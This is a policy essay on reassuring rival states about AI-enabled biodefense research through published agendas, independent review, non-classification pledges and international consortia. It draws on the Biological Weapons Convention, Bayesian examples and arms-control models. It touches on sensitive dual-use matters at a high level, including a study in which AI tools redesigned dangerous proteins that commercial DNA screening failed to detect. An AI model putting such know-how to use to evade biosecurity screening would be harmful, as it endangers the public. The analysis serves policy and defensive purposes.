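# Transparency, independent review and international cooperation in AI-enabled biodefense research

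## What biodefense research is and why other states may misread it

Biodefense is work to protect people, animals, plants and equipment against biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses, toxins and similar agents to cause harm. Armies once did nearly all of it, but health ministries, homeland security departments, universities and private contractors now do a large share. Artificial intelligence (AI) can help these researchers predict how an agent will behave, design drugs and vaccines against it, and detect unusual patterns of disease. Some biodefense work looks very much like developing the weapons it guards against. A foreign government that sees only part of this work, or none of it, may conclude that it faces a weapons program.

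Much of the writing on this problem concerns the United States, where civilian biodefense spending rose from $414 million in 2001 to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005, after someone mailed anthrax spores to American addresses. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, the security scholar Christian Enemark says he chose the American program because it is the most conspicuous, though that does not make it the most troubling. Programs in more secretive countries have received less scrutiny.

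### From air filters to dangerous agents

Most biodefense work raises little concern. According to Enemark, the plainly defensive tasks include agent detection, air filtration, decontamination, training for first responders, equipment for hospitals and outbreak monitoring. Countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that limit the harm from an agent, are usually uncontroversial too.

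Other states are most likely to be suspicious of threat characterization, which older texts call threat assessment. This is research on what an attacker's biological agent could do. *Biological Threat Assessment*, a 2004 article by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker in *Arms Control Today*, describes a range of such work, from written scenarios to computer models of imaginary attacks to making and testing new pathogens in the laboratory. The US government justified the laboratory work by arguing that if scientists already know a modified microbe defeats the standard vaccine, they can start developing a better one before anyone uses the microbe.

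A defender has to study the same questions as an attacker, such as how an agent causes disease and which drugs fail against it. In February 2004 George Korch, deputy director of a new US government laboratory called the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, summed up its threat assessment tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse." Enemark writes that the same words would describe an offensive program.

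One line from a presentation is weak evidence about a laboratory. Colonel Gerald Parker of the Department of Homeland Security, defending the center, said that its scientists would not strengthen pathogens just to see what happened, but might have to test a modified pathogen if validated information indicated that somebody else had already made one. Foreign governments could not see that information. American officials were meanwhile drawing the same kind of inference about others. In 2005 the State Department assessed that China kept some elements of an offensive program, citing, among other things, papers that Chinese military scientists had published openly. The subjects of those papers included how to detect viruses in the air, which is clearly defensive work.

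### What the treaty bans

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the governing law. It opened for signature in April 1972, entered into force in March 1975 and has 189 member states, according to the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I forbids members ever to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production," in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." It also forbids munitions and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes."

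Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether a biological agent is banned depends on its purpose, but the ban on delivery equipment has no exception for defensive work. Enemark argues that the word "designed" refers to how the equipment is engineered, not what its owner intends to do with it. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, explained that if defenders could build delivery devices, any country could assemble a complete weapon and call the parts defensive. US domestic law is looser because its definition of a banned weapon excludes delivery systems for protective purposes.

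Suppose a government laboratory makes a small amount of a bacterium that the country's licensed vaccine cannot stop. Article I allows this if the aim is to learn whether the vaccine would fail against a strain that a rival already has, and to develop a better vaccine. It prohibits the same work from the start if the aim is to use the strain against a neighbor that relies on the same vaccine. The strain, the method and most of the laboratory notes would be identical in both cases. Enemark examines a real case of this kind, one of three secret US projects that *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001. He thinks the defensive interpretation is probably fairer, but accepts that doubt must remain.

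The American plan in that case was to make a gram or less. Such a small quantity is some evidence of a defensive purpose, but weaker evidence than one might expect. Cross and Carus point out in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (October 2025) that countries have rarely kept stockpiles, and that large weapons programs have tended to rely on plants that could produce agents and fill weapons when needed.

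The line between permitted and prohibited research has also shifted. Article I of the BWC does not mention research. In 1975 a White House memorandum on how the United States would apply the treaty allowed "vulnerability studies" but gave no express authority to create new pathogens. In 1989 David Huxsoll, who commanded the US Army's institute for infectious disease research, told a Senate committee that the BWC prohibited research to make microorganisms more virulent or more stable. By the mid-2000s, Enemark writes, US agencies were doing or planning research in those areas. If one government's interpretation can change that much in fifteen years, foreign observers have reason to wonder what it is now.

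AI does not change the legal test. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), written for a student and early-career competition run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, argues that the BWC covers AI-designed pathogens because it restricts agents by purpose, whatever technology is used. The phrase about origin and method of production supports that reading. The treaty applies less clearly to in silico research, which is done entirely on computers. A sequence in a file is not yet an agent, and it is debatable whether designing an agent amounts to "developing" it. The treaty has no inspection system to settle such doubts, because a decade of work toward one collapsed in 2001.

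### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's attempt to protect itself makes other states feel less safe. They cannot be sure what it intends, so they prepare for the worst, and the first state may end up in more danger than before.

Tucker argued that threat characterization creates a "biological security dilemma." Defensive and offensive research differ mainly in intent, which is hard to judge, so cautious governments react to a rival's capabilities. A rival that fears an American breakthrough may begin similar studies, which may be defensive at first but gather momentum and become offensive. Tucker thought that US policy had made this worse. Tighter laboratory security after the attacks of September 2001 had reduced openness just when outsiders needed more of it. Secret studies, under way since the mid-1990s, also fed suspicion abroad, though officials justified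 the secrecy as a way to hide American weaknesses from terrorists. He also feared that new pathogens and know-how would leak, most likely through a trusted insider, and that the research would thus help create the threat it was meant to anticipate.

Cross and Carus doubt that the dilemma explains much, and they judge an arms race highly unlikely. By their count, only about two dozen countries have organized biological weapons programs since the start of the twentieth century, with no more than ten active at once. Fear of an enemy's program contributed to some, notably those of the Allies in the Second World War. But they argue that poorly sourced reports about Germany were used to justify the American program and did not drive it. They found no country that started a program in response to years of Russian accusations against the United States and others.

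This is a strong objection to Tucker's forecast of an arms race, and the number of suspected programs is now historically low. It is a weaker objection to his account of misperception. Cross and Carus concede that in most cases nobody knows precisely why a program began, so the record cannot show that fear of rivals was unimportant. They also list some serious misreadings. The Allies overrated Germany's program and had almost no idea of the extent of Japan's, and US intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet one. An essay collection from NTI notes that some BWC members still suspect one another.

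Reassurance means lowering another state's estimate of the chance that a program is offensive. It is worthwhile even if there is no risk of an arms race, because a government that mistakes defensive work for offensive work can refuse cooperation, expand its own secret work or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, as Article VI of the BWC permits. Disclosure will not persuade a government that makes accusations in bad faith, but it may help other countries judge those accusations.

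### What AI adds

A good guide to what a large biodefense program may soon be doing with AI is the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July update to a US plan called *The Apollo Program for Biodefense*. The commission, which sits at the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, made AI the plan's sixteenth technology priority and asked for investment in six areas:

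- surveillance and forecasting of disease across human, animal, plant and environmental data
- diagnostics, the discovery of countermeasures and response planning
- forensic tools that trace an agent to its laboratory of origin and tell natural sequences from AI-generated or AI-optimized ones
- watermarks and other marks of provenance in the output of biological design software
- secure facilities for testing AI models before release
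- screening of DNA synthesis providers, automated laboratories and other places where a digital design could become physical material.

Outbreak surveillance and DNA screening should not alarm other states. Testing AI models is more likely to, because the direct way to find out whether a model can design something dangerous is to have it try. The commission cites work from late 2025 in which researchers used AI design tools to rework dangerous proteins, and most commercial screening programs failed to detect the new sequences. The researchers were trying to strengthen the screening, but someone trying to evade it would have run much the same test. The work was effectively threat characterization, and it drew little suspicion abroad partly because the researchers published it in a journal. A defense ministry that did the same work in secret could not count on other states to assume it was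 defensive. The commission also wants federal departments to have access to advanced commercial models, and AI companies to receive threat information from the government. These measures make sense for defense, but they also give rival states more reason to wonder about the government's intentions.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, describes models that predict the effects of mutations, design working proteins and generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that a laboratory then made and confirmed. AI has also helped people more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. In one study, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with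 only the internet, but a randomized laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant improvement in completing the tasks. States already have experts, so they may gain less in relative terms. Chan and colleagues warn that even a modest gain could still matter more for states, because they can add specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories.

A government can now use AI to study many hypothetical agents without making any of them. This is safer, because agents that exist only as data cannot escape from a laboratory. But it also leaves outsiders with little to observe, which makes it harder to reassure other states that the research is defensive.

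*Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Stiefel, Essix and colleagues, 2025), another NTI publication, divides the question of whether a state has a weapons program into capacity (buildings, equipment, money and staff), capability (the knowledge to use them) and intent. Intent is the hardest to observe. Capacity is often the easiest, through declarations, publications and satellite pictures, and production plants are among its most visible forms. Stiefel and colleagues point out that Fort Detrick, the Maryland site that once housed a US biological warfare laboratory, has far more capacity now than it had then, though its research is now peaceful. Other governments can't determine the purpose of such a site from pictures, but they can ask about what the pictures show. Cross and Carus mention other traces that large military programs leave, including dedicated units,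 training exercises and written doctrine.

Computer-based design leaves very little for outsiders to observe. The same servers, software and scientists can work on a vaccine or a deadly agent, and the two look alike from outside the building. Stiefel and colleagues write that a malicious actor could now design a novel deadly agent on a home computer. The published evidence does not yet support that claim for working weapons, because somebody still has to make the design and test it. Cross and Carus quote a Cambridge researcher who calls the move into the physical world "a significant pinch point." AI therefore hides the early part of a program, where defensive and offensive work are hardest to tell apart, and leaves the later parts roughly as visible as before. Other states have some reason for suspicion. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US National Defense University, DiEuliis,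 Annett and Giordano (2025) warn that states with a lead in AI could advance research on agents under a guise of compliance.

### Four proposals and their common origin

Four proposals are meant to reduce this suspicion. A government would publish its biodefense research agenda, including what its scientists study and why. Its threat characterization projects would be examined by independent reviewers who don't run or fund the work or depend on those who do. The government would pledge not to classify work on AI-designed agents, which are pathogens or toxins whose sequence or altered properties an AI model proposed. Several countries would pool their countermeasure research in international consortia.

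All four have a precedent in Tucker's 2004 article, which called for fuller declarations, joint research with other countries, domestic oversight and unilateral restraint, though some correspond only loosely.

A published research agenda for AI-enabled biodefense would build most closely on a proposal by Tucker. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to submit yearly declarations called confidence-building measures (CBMs). Tucker wanted the American declarations to list every biodefense activity, including secret projects, but leave out technical details that could help an attacker. Agencies would be open by default and would have to justify any secrecy. Stiefel and colleagues restated the idea in 2025, with AI among their reasons, and recommended stronger and more modern CBMs. They were writing about bioscience in general, so an agenda specific to AI-enabled biodefense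 would extend their proposal.

Tucker proposed a formal system for conducting threat assessment research jointly with Canada and the European Union, and saw Russia as a possible partner if it opened its military laboratories. Working with partners would show that the United States was not acting alone. The consortium proposal applies this cooperation to countermeasures, which are less sensitive. Tucker also favored broad-spectrum treatments because they do not target one particular agent, so nobody could mistake them for weapons work. Others have partly restated the idea of cooperation for AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense calls for investment together with international partners, and INHR, a nonprofit with an office in Geneva, asks governments in its *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) to share information about threats where AI and biology meet.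 Neither sets out a research consortium, and the AI version extends the older idea.

Tucker suggested oversight within the US government, through a board drawn from several departments and reports to the intelligence committees of Congress. He admitted that officials might collude to defeat it. Review by people with no stake in the program would address that risk more directly. DiEuliis and colleagues call for international norms on auditing and validating AI models, but they are referring to models used to monitor for outbreaks and treaty violations. Independent review of AI-enabled threat characterization would extend what these sources propose.

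Tucker thought the most effective step might be for the US president to renounce developing more harmful microbes for threat assessment, except where another country had already made one, and to urge other states to do the same. INHR comes near to this by recommending that governments testing AI models avoid laboratory work that could create dangerous biological constructs, and use safe substitutes if they need experiments. The bodies that endorsed INHR's recommendations include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, St Petersburg State University and a biosecurity center at Tianjin University. This is an unusual mix for a document on biological weapons, but none of these bodies can commit a government.

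However, the pledge would forbid only hiding something, not making it, so it would permit research that Tucker wanted to stop, as long as the government did it openly. It extends his rule that openness should be the default by removing the exception he allowed for rare cases where secrecy might keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. That exception matters because a government that cannot classify its results may have to show an attacker which of its defenses fail.

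## Deciding whether openness is worth its risks

A government considering a disclosure about its biodefense work can ask two questions. Would an offensive program find the same disclosure harder to make than a defensive one would? And who could use the information to carry out an attack? If an offensive program could reveal the same information just as easily, the disclosure gives other states no reason to think better of the program that makes it. If nobody could use the information in an attack, releasing it carries little risk.

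A public statement that a program is peaceful does no harm, but it reassures nobody because any country can issue one. Publishing a list of the strains that defeat a widely used vaccine would be more reassuring, since an offensive program would be very reluctant to prompt its intended victims to start work on a better vaccine. But the list would also tell other attackers which strains to use. Letting foreign scientists choose which laboratories they enter falls between these two cases. An offensive program would have a lot to hide before they came, and far fewer people would learn what they saw than could read a published list.

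### How far a disclosure should move a rival

Bayes' rule is the standard method for working out how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. To take an example with illustrative numbers, suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a country's biodefense program is really offensive. This is like believing that 20 of 100 similar countries have offensive programs and 80 have defensive ones, without knowing which are which.

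The country then publishes its research agenda. Assume that 80% of defensive programs would publish one, and that 60% of offensive programs would too, because a government can leave the offensive work out. That makes 64 defensive publishers and 12 offensive ones. The rival's estimate should fall to 12 out of 76, or about 16%.

An outside review is harder to fake. If 80% of defensive programs would agree to one and pass, only 10% of offensive programs could pass, and all the others would decline, then passing lowers the estimated probability that a program is offensive from 20% to about 3%. Declining raises it to about 53%.

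| What the rival sees | Offensive programs (of 20) | Defensive programs (of 80) | Rival's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda published | 12 | 64 | 16% |
| No agenda published | 8 | 16 | 33% |
| Review passed | 2 | 64 | 3% |
| Review declined | 18 | 16 | 53% |

Defensive programs cooperate at the same rate in both cases. The review reassures more only because so few offensive programs could get through it.

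Neither measure lowers suspicion on average. The rival's average estimate across all 100 countries is still 20% after the review. The review lowers suspicion of the countries that passed and raises it for the 34 that declined, 16 of which have nothing to hide.

Iraq was in that position before the 2003 war. As Coe and Vaynman recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, above all those of presidential palaces and the office that handled Saddam Hussein's personal security. He feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow him, and he had reason to, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In the example above, if the rival had assumed that 60% of defensive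 programs would decline a review, instead of 20%, a refusal would have raised its estimate only to 27%.

The rival's starting estimate also matters. If a rival began at 80%, a passed review would lower its estimate to 33%, but that rival would still be more worried than the one in the example was at the start.

### Weighing reassurance against exposure

Suppose that a disclosure cuts the chance of a rival starting a weapons program by 1 percentage point, but raises the chance of somebody exploiting a weakness it reveals by 0.2 points. If P is the harm from a rival program and E is the harm from an exploited weakness, the expected gain is 0.01 × P and the expected loss is 0.002 × E. The disclosure does more good than harm if E is less than five times P.

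Five is not necessarily a comfortable margin, because the two harms are of different kinds. An exploited weakness means an actual attack, whereas a rival's program may never lead to one. Cross and Carus write that most past programs had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed effective weapons, and that the only large-scale use was Japan's against China in the Second World War. If the rival's program would be like most past programs, E could easily be more than five times P. If it would resemble the Soviet program, which employed tens of thousands of people for decades, E might well be smaller than P.

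The 0.2 points could also be far too high, because an attacker who learns of a weakness still has to make a weapon that works. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies why weapons programs fail, describes this difficulty in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an NTI essay collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues. Iraq worked on biological weapons from 1974 to 1996 with ample money and foreign equipment. It produced large quantities of liquid agent but never weaponized it effectively, partly because it lacked people with the right experience.

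To connect the Bayesian example to the break-even example, we need to know how much a fall in suspicion reduces the chance of a rival weapons program, which neither example includes. Publishing the agenda lowered the rival's suspicion by about 4 points. For that to cut the chance of a program by 1 point, each point of lost suspicion would have to cut it by a quarter of a point. The review lowered suspicion by 17 points, so a cut of about a seventeenth of a point for each point of lost suspicion would be enough.

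Nobody knows any of these inputs well. The best evidence on the starting estimate is a study cited in the introduction to the NTI collection. Since 1915, governments or analysts have suspected 44 countries of pursuing biological weapons. Of these, 23 had or probably had a program, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Suspicions have therefore been right about half the time, but that is an average over a century and is weak evidence about any particular laboratory today. The count itself is disputable, because there is no generally accepted list of past programs.

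Estimating what share of offensive programs would publish an agenda or pass a review is even harder, because a program that deceived everyone would be recorded as defensive. The evidence on how often innocent countries stay silent is slightly better. Bertherat and colleagues report that, by December 2023, 47 BWC members had never submitted a yearly declaration. That is more than four times the largest number of offensive programs that Cross and Carus believe ever ran at once, so most of the silent countries must have innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff.

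There have been too few biological attacks for anyone to estimate how often disclosure contributes to them. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, where participants found that the near absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation." Some participants wanted the United States to release more information to counter foreign disinformation. Panelists replied that it would take significant work to establish what officials could release without compromising sensitive capabilities.

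Governments also don't update their beliefs as neatly as Bayes' rule requires. Nathan Paxton of NTI, in his essay for the collection, notes that intelligence agencies tend to rely on military indicators, while political leaders give more weight to personal impressions of their opponents and to vivid or costly gestures. A long technical agenda might therefore persuade a rival's analysts but not its president.

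Even a disclosure that shows a program's purpose is defensive may alarm a rival by showing how capable the program is. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that are racing to deploy a dangerous military technology and can sacrifice safety for speed. In the model, information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending partly on how close those capabilities turn out to be. Biodefense is not such a race if both programs are honest, but a government that publishes evidence of a large lead in AI-enabled design should not assume that the evidence will reassure everyone.

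Officials can use the calculation to work out what they would have to believe for a disclosure to be worthwhile, and someone can then challenge those beliefs one at a time. The inputs are too poor for the calculation to determine what a government should do.

### When no level of openness works

A government can choose how open to be, but it may find that any level of openness high enough to convince its rival is too dangerous. Coe and Vaynman modeled this problem.

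Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals build arms when they could usually negotiate the settlement that an arms race would have produced, and save the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in. They therefore look for a reason why states refuse inspections that would leave both sides better off.

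In the model, one state may arm and the other watches it. In each period, the watching state makes an offer or takes a costly action, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in weapons. Monitors make the watching state more likely to detect a secret investment, but they may also learn things that would help that state win a conflict.

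A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Openness must be high enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also be low enough that the watching state would not prefer to exploit what it has learned, which they call the security requirement. With the notation slightly simplified, cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces a usable weapon, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheat would gain by having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work. S is the joint benefit of keeping the deal, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. δ is a number just below 1 that discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from cheating,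 which includes λ because, in the model, a finished weapon becomes public knowledge at once. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

Some illustrative values show how the two requirements can conflict. If we treat δ as 1 and set λ to 0.1, k to 1, S to 10 and G to 50, the temptation is 4 and the expected loss is 1 + 9τ, so the watching state needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting secret work. If the weapon is more valuable and G is 80, it needs at least a two-in-three chance. If the other state cannot safely allow monitoring that gives more than a one-in-two chance, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second, however much both sides would gain from it. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both states may arm.

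Britain between the world wars faced a choice much like the one a biodefense program faces now. France would not accept limits on armies and air forces without inspections. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors would discover how low some stocks of war material had become, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard." Ministers also worried that the French, whom Britain had promised to help defend, might conclude that the promise was worthless. The great powers did manage to limit battleships without inspections, because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

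A threat characterization laboratory is especially hard to inspect because the best evidence of its defensive purpose also shows where the defenses fail. That evidence is a full record of which agent the scientists tested, which vaccine they tested it against and what they did about the result. Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security that is severe when the information that would show compliance sits alongside other secrets. In these laboratories, much of that information is itself secret.

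*Dual Use Deception*, which Vaynman later wrote with the political scientist Tristan Volpe, extends the argument to technologies with civilian uses. Volpe explains in the NTI collection why this work puts biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control. Peaceful and military work look alike, so inspectors need a lot of access. Biotechnology is also spread through the civilian economy and defensive research, so that access would expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Civilian nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's other forces, which helps explain why states accept nuclear inspections. The BWC is the only formal agreement Volpe found in the dead zone, and its drafters deliberately left out verification.

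The model is probably too optimistic about biology in assuming that the watching state never mistakes innocent work for cheating. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results much, but that a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain, because a state could be punished even if it complied. In biodefense, false alarms are the main danger. Yassif, Korol and Kane, in their essay for the NTI collection, accept that even intrusive inspections may not show whether a country is developing weapons. If so, there may be no workable level of openness even for a state with nothing else to protect, because unlimited access would still not show whether it was developing weapons.

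In another respect, the model is too strict because it describes a deal that either holds or does not. A government can disclose part of its biodefense work without a deal. It can benefit from lowering a rival's suspicion from 20% to 16%, even if nothing it could safely reveal would bring that suspicion close to zero.

States can also change the trade-off by changing how the monitoring works. In the early 1980s both superpowers came to reject inspections of any missile site at any time, because these would have exposed too many secrets. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed more limited inspections instead, and at one missile plant a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The 2025 paper *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that safeguards built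 into computer hardware could similarly ease the conflict between transparency and security in AI. Such a safeguard might one day confirm which models a biodefense laboratory had run, but it would not reveal why the scientists had run them.

A commentary in War on the Rocks, which applies Coe and Vaynman's work to AI agreements, lists questions to ask about any such agreement: what others must observe, who must reveal it, what else the observers would learn, and whether they would detect a violation in time to act. Biodefense officials could ask the same questions about a planned disclosure before deciding which details to withhold.

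### Terrorists as a second audience

In Coe and Vaynman's model, only the rival state receives the disclosed information. That state has a reason not to misuse what it learns, because it would lose the benefits of the deal. A terrorist group can also read a public disclosure, and it has no such benefits to lose.

Publication also lets groups outside any government read the material, which makes the calculation less favorable. Suppose that in the break-even example these readers add another 0.1 points to the chance that a weakness is exploited, bringing the total increase from 0.2 to 0.3 points. Disclosure would then do more harm than good once an exploited weakness was more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a rival program, instead of five times. Showing the material in confidence to a rival's experts would avoid most of the extra risk, but it would do less to persuade everyone else.

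Openness helps dissuade states from making biological weapons, but it can also make it harder to keep materials and expertise from terrorists. Yassif, Korol and Kane argue that rich states can usually obtain the means to make these weapons, so the best way to stop them is to influence their intentions. Terrorists may be beyond persuasion, so the best way to stop them is to deny them materials and expertise.

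There is some evidence that terrorists pay attention to what is said publicly about biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. He was responding to general warnings, not to leaked laboratory results, and his group never got beyond exploring the idea. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, had money, equipment and trained scientists, but tried for six years to make biological weapons and failed. Buchanan and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants thought that almost no terrorist groups want such weapons, and that the few apocalyptic groups that might are too small to develop them.

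The extra 0.1 points may therefore be too high for most disclosures. A group without a laboratory can do little with the news that a vaccine fails against a certain strain, and a state with a large program can often find that out for itself. The information is most useful to groups with enough skill to use it but not enough to have produced it. If AI tools move more groups into that range, the same disclosure will carry more risk.

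Some weaknesses in US biodefense are already public. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that the COVID-19 pandemic showed the world how slowly the United States detected a new virus and how badly it distributed protective equipment. She also describes a US network of air sensors that still produces false alarms after two decades of development. An attacker would learn almost nothing new from a research agenda that mentions problems like these. Most of the danger comes from publishing specific results, such as which change to an agent defeats which drug.

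### Does misperception cause weapons programs?

The argument for openness has so far depended on the assumption that a government is more likely to make biological weapons if it suspects its rival of making them. Cross and Carus doubt that this happens often. Bertherat and colleagues at UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, think it has happened and could happen again.

Bertherat and colleagues at UNIDIR cite the First World War, when German agents tried to infect the animals of enemy and neutral countries. Other governments knew only some of the details, but these attempts led several states to take an interest in offensive programs between the wars. The researchers also cite two earlier studies of the origins of weapons programs, both of which found that governments had often acted on, or pointed to, a belief that an enemy was already armed.

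Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that fear of Germany was part of the motive for the American biological weapons program in the Second World War, and that Allied intelligence expected Germany to load biological agents into its V-1 flying bombs. Germany never produced biological weapons, because Hitler had forbidden it. Cross and Carus see the reports about Germany more as a justification for the American program than a cause, and they point to the influence of scientific advisers.

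Both cases support transparency less than they seem to. Germany did carry out sabotage in the First World War, so better information would have confirmed other countries' fears. The fear of German weapons in the 1940s was mistaken, but no government at war would have opened its laboratories to correct it.

Cross and Carus offer a different account of why biological weapons programs begin. Enthusiastic scientists, such as Frederick Banting in Canada and Paul Fildes in Britain, pressed for programs with only vague ideas about military use. Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents against guerrillas. Most programs since 1945 have belonged to intelligence and security services that wanted to assassinate opponents of the regime. A foreign country's openness would not have stopped any of these programs, because fear of that country's weapons did not drive them.

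Arms races need visible weapons. Governments could count one another's battleships and missiles and try to match them, but a government can't measure a rival's secret biological program well enough to know whether it has caught up. Britain, France and the United States all gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence, even though the Soviet Union was still a threat.

Cross and Carus also point out that Russia's accusations led no country to start a program, but this argument is less convincing. They report that world opinion outside Russia and its allies seems to have rejected the accusations, so the episode doesn't show how governments would react to an accusation they believed.

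Supporters of transparency could also reply that even if a program's advocates cite fear of a rival only to justify the program, that argument may win them their budget, and convincing evidence that the rival's work is defensive would make it harder to use. Cross and Carus would probably answer that the advocates would find another argument, since in their account some programs began without any military purpose and the people behind them looked for one later.

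The introduction to the NTI collection sums up the UNIDIR position as transparency being "necessary but not sufficient." The claim that transparency is not sufficient is hard to dispute. Bertherat and colleagues themselves say it is unlikely to work alone and that states also need ways to clear up doubts and investigate allegations. It is more doubtful that transparency is necessary. Few programs are suspected today, so most states have evidently held back from developing biological weapons without much transparency from their rivals. Cross and Carus think states held back because the weapons are not very useful.

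That explanation is less reassuring about the future. Yassif, Korol and Kane argue that advances in biology and growing tension among the United States, China and Russia could make the weapons more attractive. Cross and Carus reply that the number of programs has not risen despite years of rapid scientific progress. They are right about the record so far, but the historical average is least informative about the few states whose suspicions matter most.

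Misperception can also lead to war. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because it believed Iraq had weapons that did not exist. Coe and Vaynman argue that full inspections would have prevented the war if Iraq could have accepted them safely. The benefits of reassurance should therefore include preventing wars as well as rival programs.

If Cross and Carus are right, the link between suspicion and new programs is weak. If each point of lost suspicion removed only a fiftieth of a point of risk, the outside review in the example would cut the chance of a rival program by about a third of a point. With the original 0.2 points of exposure, and counting no other benefit, the review would stop being worthwhile once an exploited weakness did about 1.7 times as much harm as a rival program. On those assumptions, a government would still have good reason to make disclosures that help almost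 no attacker, but it would need a much stronger case for revealing which of its defenses fail.

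## Publishing a research agenda

A published research agenda would list the projects that a government is running or planning, with the reason for each. BWC members could build on the form for declaring biodefense programs that is already part of their yearly confidence-building measures (CBMs). But most of that form dates from 1991, and it deals mainly with facilities, staff and funding. An agenda for AI-enabled biodefense would also have to explain what scientists are using AI for.

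### What the existing form covers

There are six CBM forms, and biodefense research comes under the second part of Form A. UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) reprints it with advice for the officials who fill it in. A government first states whether it has a biodefense program anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. New Zealand, for example, reported that it had none. A government that does have one gives its objectives, its funding, the share spent through contractors and an organization chart. It also summarizes its main research in areas such as prophylaxis (preventing disease, for instance with vaccines), virulence, detection and treatment. For each site that devotes a substantial share of its resources to the program, it then adds:

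- the address, and the laboratory floor area at each level of biological containment
- the number of staff, divided into military and civilian, and into scientists, engineers, technicians and administrators
- funding for research, for development and for testing
- the publication policy and a list of the past year's public papers
- the microbes and toxins studied, and any outdoor work with biological aerosols.

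Germany's return for 2011, which UNODA uses as a worked example, shows how much a willing government can disclose. The defense ministry spent about €9.1 million, roughly 13% of it through contractors. Its microbiology institute in Munich had 65 staff and 1,325 square meters of laboratories, none of them at the highest containment level. The interior ministry declared two workshops that cost €5,179. The defense ministry also reported that it had posted the objectives and a summary of every project in its medical defense research online, so Germany already had something close to a published agenda for at least that part of its program.

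The form has no field for computer models, their training data or designs that exist only as files. Officials could mention in silico research under "other related research," but nothing on the form prompts them to. The Munich institute did include one line on its sequence databases and software tools for identifying strains. A team that used AI to design hundreds of hypothetical agents in an ordinary office would have no laboratory floor area to report.

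### How many states take part

Participation has improved a lot. The United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a transcript of a meeting in Geneva, records 113 returns in 2024, the most ever, and 102 by mid-August 2025. Of the BWC's roughly 190 members, the number that had never submitted a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. But only about 35% of the 2025 returns were public, and the rest were available only to other BWC members.

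Stiefel and colleagues report that only nine countries have submitted a return every year since 1987: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. A perfect record is weak evidence that a program is defensive. The Soviet Union submitted the first few returns in Russia's record while running a huge offensive program.

In *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues reported what 53 experts from 24 countries thought of the system. The researchers held 37 interviews between May 2023 and January 2024, 23 with members of national delegations and the rest with independent experts. They promised not to attribute remarks, coded the responses under 73 topics, and concentrated on topics that came up in at least ten interviews and on some chosen in advance.

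Many interviewees worried that returns leave things out, by mistake or on purpose. Several thought that governments share only what they want to. Some also said that the forms are outdated. Laboratory space and staff numbers reveal less than they used to, because small teams can now do research that once required large-scale production. Lists of scientific papers add little when anyone can find them online. Interviewees suggested that descriptions of research programs would be more useful, which is an argument for publishing an agenda.

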